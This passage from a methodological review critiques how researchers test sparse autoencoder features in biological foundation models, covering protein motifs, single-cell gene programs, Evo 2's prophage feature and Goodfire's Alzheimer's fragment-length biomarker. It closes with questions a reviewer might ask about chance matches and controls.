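| Lindsey and colleagues | One Evo 2 feature, one label | Matthews correlation | Not needed for one feature | Trained classifier | 80 genomes with 386 prophages |
| Goodfire | Nine features from a dictionary of unstated size, then 2,478 measurements | Chosen in at least 90 of 100 resamples | Not stated | Two other classes of blood marker | 25 people from a second cohort |

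### How many matches chance would produce

An F1 above 0.5 is easier to reach than it sounds because Simon and Zou computed recall by region. One feature fires on two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of residues long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by residue and 1.0 when counted by domain. Counting by domain is reasonable, but a feature with a recall of 1.0 then needs a precision of only slightly more than one third to exceed an F1 of 0.5, so almost two-thirds of its activations can lie outside the concept.

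The researchers also tried five activation thresholds for each feature-concept pair and kept the best, making about 22 million comparisons per layer. Testing on held-out proteins removes most lucky matches, but they chose those proteins at random and describe no step to keep related ones in the same set. A feature that recognizes a single protein family could therefore pass in both sets, so the held-out results are weak evidence about unfamiliar proteins.

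Hou and colleagues scored each feature-motif pair by AUROC, the probability that a random residue inside the motif has a higher activation than a random residue outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Across motifs, the best feature had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE of the same size. They left out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated residues because a feature in a large dictionary might match those by luck.

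That limit may be too low. If activations varied continuously and residues were independent, the best of 40,960 unrelated features would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on a motif with 20 residues. Real activations are mostly zero, which lowers this figure, but neighbouring residues resemble each other, which raises it. The added penalty makes neighbours more alike, so the new SAE may produce more chance matches than the standard one, which could explain part of the gain from 0.80 to 0.88.

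Hou and colleagues did not repeat the control with shuffled model weights because Simon and Zou had already run one. But that control used a smaller model, a different dictionary and a different statistic, so it doesn't give the chance level for this search. Shifting the motif labels along each protein and rerunning the search with both SAEs would give that level.

A feature can also get a high AUROC by detecting something simpler than the motif. One feature matched 17 motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It fired in 96% of 320 proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly sampled proteins. Much of its score probably comes from distinguishing the end of the chain from the rest. A fairer test would compare the motif with the ends of other proteins.

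### Labelling features by their top genes

Kendiukhov labelled each feature by taking the 20 genes that activated it most and testing whether any known pathway or process contained more of them than expected. This gave at least one label to 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which tests the correction covered. If Kendiukhov corrected separately for each feature and each of the five databases, a feature with random top genes could have up to a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of getting a label. He also doesn't state which background genes he used. Genes for basic functions such as making proteins are overrepresented among the genes active in a cell, so 20 random active genes can look enriched when the test compares them with the whole genome. Running the same procedure on random sets of 20 active genes would show how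 many labels chance produces.

The AIDO.Cell researchers labeled 64% of their features, compared with about 34% of the model's neurons. They let the number of top genes vary from feature to feature, with a median of about 25. If neurons spread their activity over more genes, their lists will be longer, and list length alone can change how often the test gives a positive result.

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* also reports that the features' labels were more specific than the neurons', but independent component analysis gave almost the same specificity as the SAE. The researchers acknowledge that the SAE's advantage here is over neurons, not over every other way of splitting up the activity. They don't give the share of independent components with a label, so the SAE's 64% may not be an advantage over this simpler method. The abstract reports the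 64% and 34% without mentioning independent components.

### Three transcription factors out of 48

A feature's label shows that its top genes belong together, but not that the model has learned which genes control others. Kendiukhov tested for this using 100 knockdowns from an experiment that reduced the activity of one gene at a time. In 48 of them, the gene coded for a transcription factor, a protein that turns other genes up or down. For each knockdown, he looked for Geneformer features whose activation changed, then checked whether their top genes included the genes that factor is known to control.

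At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns, but only three of the 48 factors (6.2%) produced changes that matched their known targets. Kendiukhov then trained new SAEs on a wider range of cells and found zero, four, five and one matches in the four layers he tested.

The matches may all be due to chance. The four new layers produced 10 matches in 192 tests. Kendiukhov does not state the significance level for this step, but a 5% false-positive rate would give 9.6 matches on average. In the one layer where he compared the old and new SAEs, no factor passed with both.

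He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs, but the result could also come from a test with little power. Each knockdown had only 20 cells and changed 2.5 features on average, and he acknowledges that the database of known targets is incomplete. Running the same test on the raw gene measurements from those cells would help as a positive control. If the raw measurements don't reveal the known targets either, the test can't show what the model has failed to learn.

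The 92% figure also needs a control. The test compared the knockdown cells with 100,000 gene positions from untreated cells, and positions in one cell are not independent. Repeatedly labeling 20 untreated cells as knockdown cells and rerunning the test would show how often a feature appears to change when no gene has been knocked down.

Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-labelled features, one at a time. Typically, this disturbed the model's predictions 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the feature's label as for other genes. Part of this difference is expected, because the label came from the genes where the feature was most active, and switching off a feature has little direct effect where it was already inactive. The same experiment on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, although Kendiukhov attributes this to having to use placeholder values for gene activity.

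### Replicating the prophage feature

Evo 2's prophage feature is one of the few published features that another group has retested. Lindsey and colleagues ran the model and its released SAE on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 prophages at known locations. Because the feature had already been chosen, this was a single test and needed no correction for the size of the dictionary.

They scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0 for guessing, and accounts for how rare prophages are. The feature averaged 0.636 after they smoothed the signal and merged nearby activations. A classifier trained on labelled sequences with Evo 2's activity as input scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79.

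This is a successful replication of the association, since one feature learned without labels performed nearly as well as a trained classifier on average. But its performance varied a lot between genomes. In some, the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or fired in unrelated places. A figure showing only one genome where the feature worked well would be misleading, so a paper that proposes a detector should report its score for every genome.

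Performance also depends on the test set. The Evo 2 classifier scored 0.966 on a test with equal numbers of viral and bacterial fragments but 0.680 on whole genomes. Across the models Lindsey and colleagues tested, the false-positive rate rose two- to tenfold on whole genomes, which contain other mobile DNA that resembles prophages. A screen that compares clear positives with easy negatives can overstate performance in the same way.

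### The Alzheimer's biomarker

The most prominent claim of a new finding concerns Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people by the DNA fragments in their blood, using samples from 81 people. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and used gradients to find which features the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

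They then tested fragment length directly, without the features. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90 of them. A simple model using these 11 reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a second cohort, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.95.

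Resampling the same 81 people doesn't protect against luck, because a chance difference among them will appear in most resamples. If the rule had been to select a measure whenever it passed p < 0.05 in a resample, a measure unrelated to the disease would need a z of about 3.24 in the original data to be selected in 90% of resamples. About three of 2,478 unrelated measures would reach that z.

The second cohort protects against this and is the strongest part of the study. If the 25 people were split evenly between patients and controls, an AUROC at least this far from 0.5 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease in another dataset (AUROC 0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't detecting a general sign of neurodegeneration.

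The evidence that fragment length works better than earlier markers is weaker. A model based on chemical marks on the DNA scored 0.55, and one based on the DNA's cells of origin scored 0.54. But the interval for the 0.55 runs from 0.29 to 0.79, and its gap from fragment length's 0.78 would be only 1.4 standard errors if the two scores were independent. Goodfire also tried combinations of the three types of marker on the same 25 people, and the best scored 0.84. As the highest of at least six scores from so few people, it probably overstates performance. Measuring an AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05 would take about 330 people, with equal numbers in each group.

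Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a difference in the samples rather than the disease. The two cohorts differed in age, diagnosis and sample collection, so the result isn't specific to one cohort. The result could still be an artefact if staff in both cohorts handled patients' blood differently from controls' blood. Having staff store and process all samples in the same way, without knowing who is ill, would rule this out.

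How much the SAE contributed is debatable. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, and a researcher who thought of trying it here could have compared three types of marker with little need to correct for multiple testing. The SAE led the researchers to consider length when they expected chemical marks to matter most. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research post's description, "an early proof-of-concept", seems more accurate, and Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

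### Known annotations and new discoveries

Comparing features with a database gives two measures of coverage. One is the share of features that match something known, which is 25% in Simon and Zou's best layer. The other is the share of known concepts that at least one feature matches, which is 143 of 433 (33%) for Simon and Zou and 114 of 270 motifs (42%) for Hou and colleagues. Neither measure is evidence that the unmatched features are discoveries.

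A feature may match no database entry because the database is incomplete, because the feature tracks a laboratory batch, or because it exists in only one training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features of scGPT, Geneformer and a third model capture both technical and biological signals. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that separate cells grown in a dish from tissue taken from the body. If a screen took patient samples from one of these sources and controls from the other, such features would look like markers of disease.

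Kendiukhov examined the unlabelled features in four layers of Geneformer. Between 95% and 98.5% of them belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together and that included labelled ones. But each layer had only six to twelve groups, which held at least 96% of all features, so almost any feature would qualify. Kendiukhov points this out and concludes only that most unlabelled features are not random noise. Even that seems too strong, since features can be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology.

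Simon and Zou have somewhat better evidence. They had a language model describe 1,200 randomly chosen features and then predict, from the descriptions, how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the true activations was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many unlabelled features therefore respond to something consistent. But the language model used the proteins' database records for both the descriptions and the predictions, so the test favours features that known biology can explain.

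They also used features to find labels missing from Swiss-Prot. One feature fires on a particular residue in the Nudix box, a known motif. It fired strongly on a protein that has no label for the motif in Swiss-Prot but does in InterPro, another database. A second feature found a missing label for a known type of enzyme domain in the same way. A third suggested binding sites that nobody has yet confirmed.

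These are useful corrections, but the motif and the domain were already known. InterPro identifies them largely from sequence patterns, so it is not a very different kind of evidence. Because Simon and Zou chose a few examples, their results don't show how often a feature is right when it disagrees with the database.

Lindsey and colleagues provide a rate for whole models, though not for features. Their models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and the researchers reviewed every one. They judged 22 (7%) to be likely viruses and 92 (30%) to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus or were probably something else. So an apparent false positive is sometimes a missing label, but usually the evidence is much weaker. Agreement between models did not settle the matter either. Of the regions that at least ten models flagged, nine were likely viruses and ten had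 only weak signs. (The paper puts the total at 22, but its categories add up to 27.)

Bonnie Berger, the senior author of the study by Gujral and colleagues, told MIT News that identifying features has "the potential to reveal novel biological insights". Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, have the same ambition for protein models. Researchers could measure this potential by removing a third of the known concepts from the database, nominating "new" features by their usual rules, and counting how many nominations match a removed concept. The result would be somewhat optimistic, because known concepts are probably easier to find than unknown ones. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, used simulated data, where the true variables are known exactly, but variables may be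 harder to recover from real cells.

### Tests against laboratory measurements

Laboratory measurements can test features without relying on existing labels. Hou and colleagues used measurements of how mutations change the stability of 412 protein domains. They selected 1,404 features that together predicted these changes in 285 of the domains, then tested the selection on the other 127, none of which shared more than 30% of its sequence with the first group. The median rank correlation with the measurements was 0.61 in both groups, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 without the selection.

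This split is stricter than Simon and Zou's because it separates related proteins. But it supports the 1,404 features only as a set, so any one of them could still be unrelated to stability. Hou and colleagues also designed new proteins by strengthening these features, but checked them only with a program that estimates stability and left laboratory tests to future work.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* tests features that match known functions. The researchers counted the positions in a protein where a mutation reduced such a feature's activation. The more positions the mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in laboratory experiments, which the researchers had not used to choose the features. This is good evidence that the labelled features matter to real proteins, but the test doesn't cover unlabelled features.

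*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a new finding. The researchers looked for features correlated with the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) unfold. The features recovered known stabilizing factors, such as the chemical bonds that hold parts of the protein together, and also highlighted residues that nobody had linked to stability, which the researchers present as candidates. They interpreted the features by hand, which makes it easy to favour explanations that fit what an expert expects.

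A laboratory could test such candidates by mutating each residue and measuring the protein's unfolding temperature. The researchers should state the expected direction of the change in advance and also mutate residues from features that don't correlate with stability. Many mutations make a protein less stable, so a lower unfolding temperature after mutating the candidate residues would be weak evidence without that comparison.

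### Questions for a reviewer

These questions apply to any screen, including one that offers only a list of candidates:

- How many features, layers, labels, activation thresholds and trained dictionaries did the researchers try, including those they don't report?
- What is the independent unit (a person, a cell, a protein family), and did the test treat it as one observation?
- How many hits does the whole procedure produce when the researchers shuffle the labels between those units?
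- Does the correction cover the entire search or only the tests for one feature?
- How well does a simpler method, such as independent components, do on the same measure?
- Do the hits represent separate findings, or do many respond to the same thing?

A paper that claims a discovery should also answer these:

- Did the researchers fix the feature, its threshold and its description before they looked at the held-out data?
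- Are there related proteins, or people from the same clinic, on both sides of the split?
- How many models did they test on the held-out data, and would the claim still matter if the true value were at the weak end of the confidence interval?
- For a feature with no known label, what experiment could show that the proposed meaning is wrong?
- Of all the unlabelled candidates they followed up, how many failed?
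- Have they released the model version, the SAE and the feature's number, so that another group can test the same feature?
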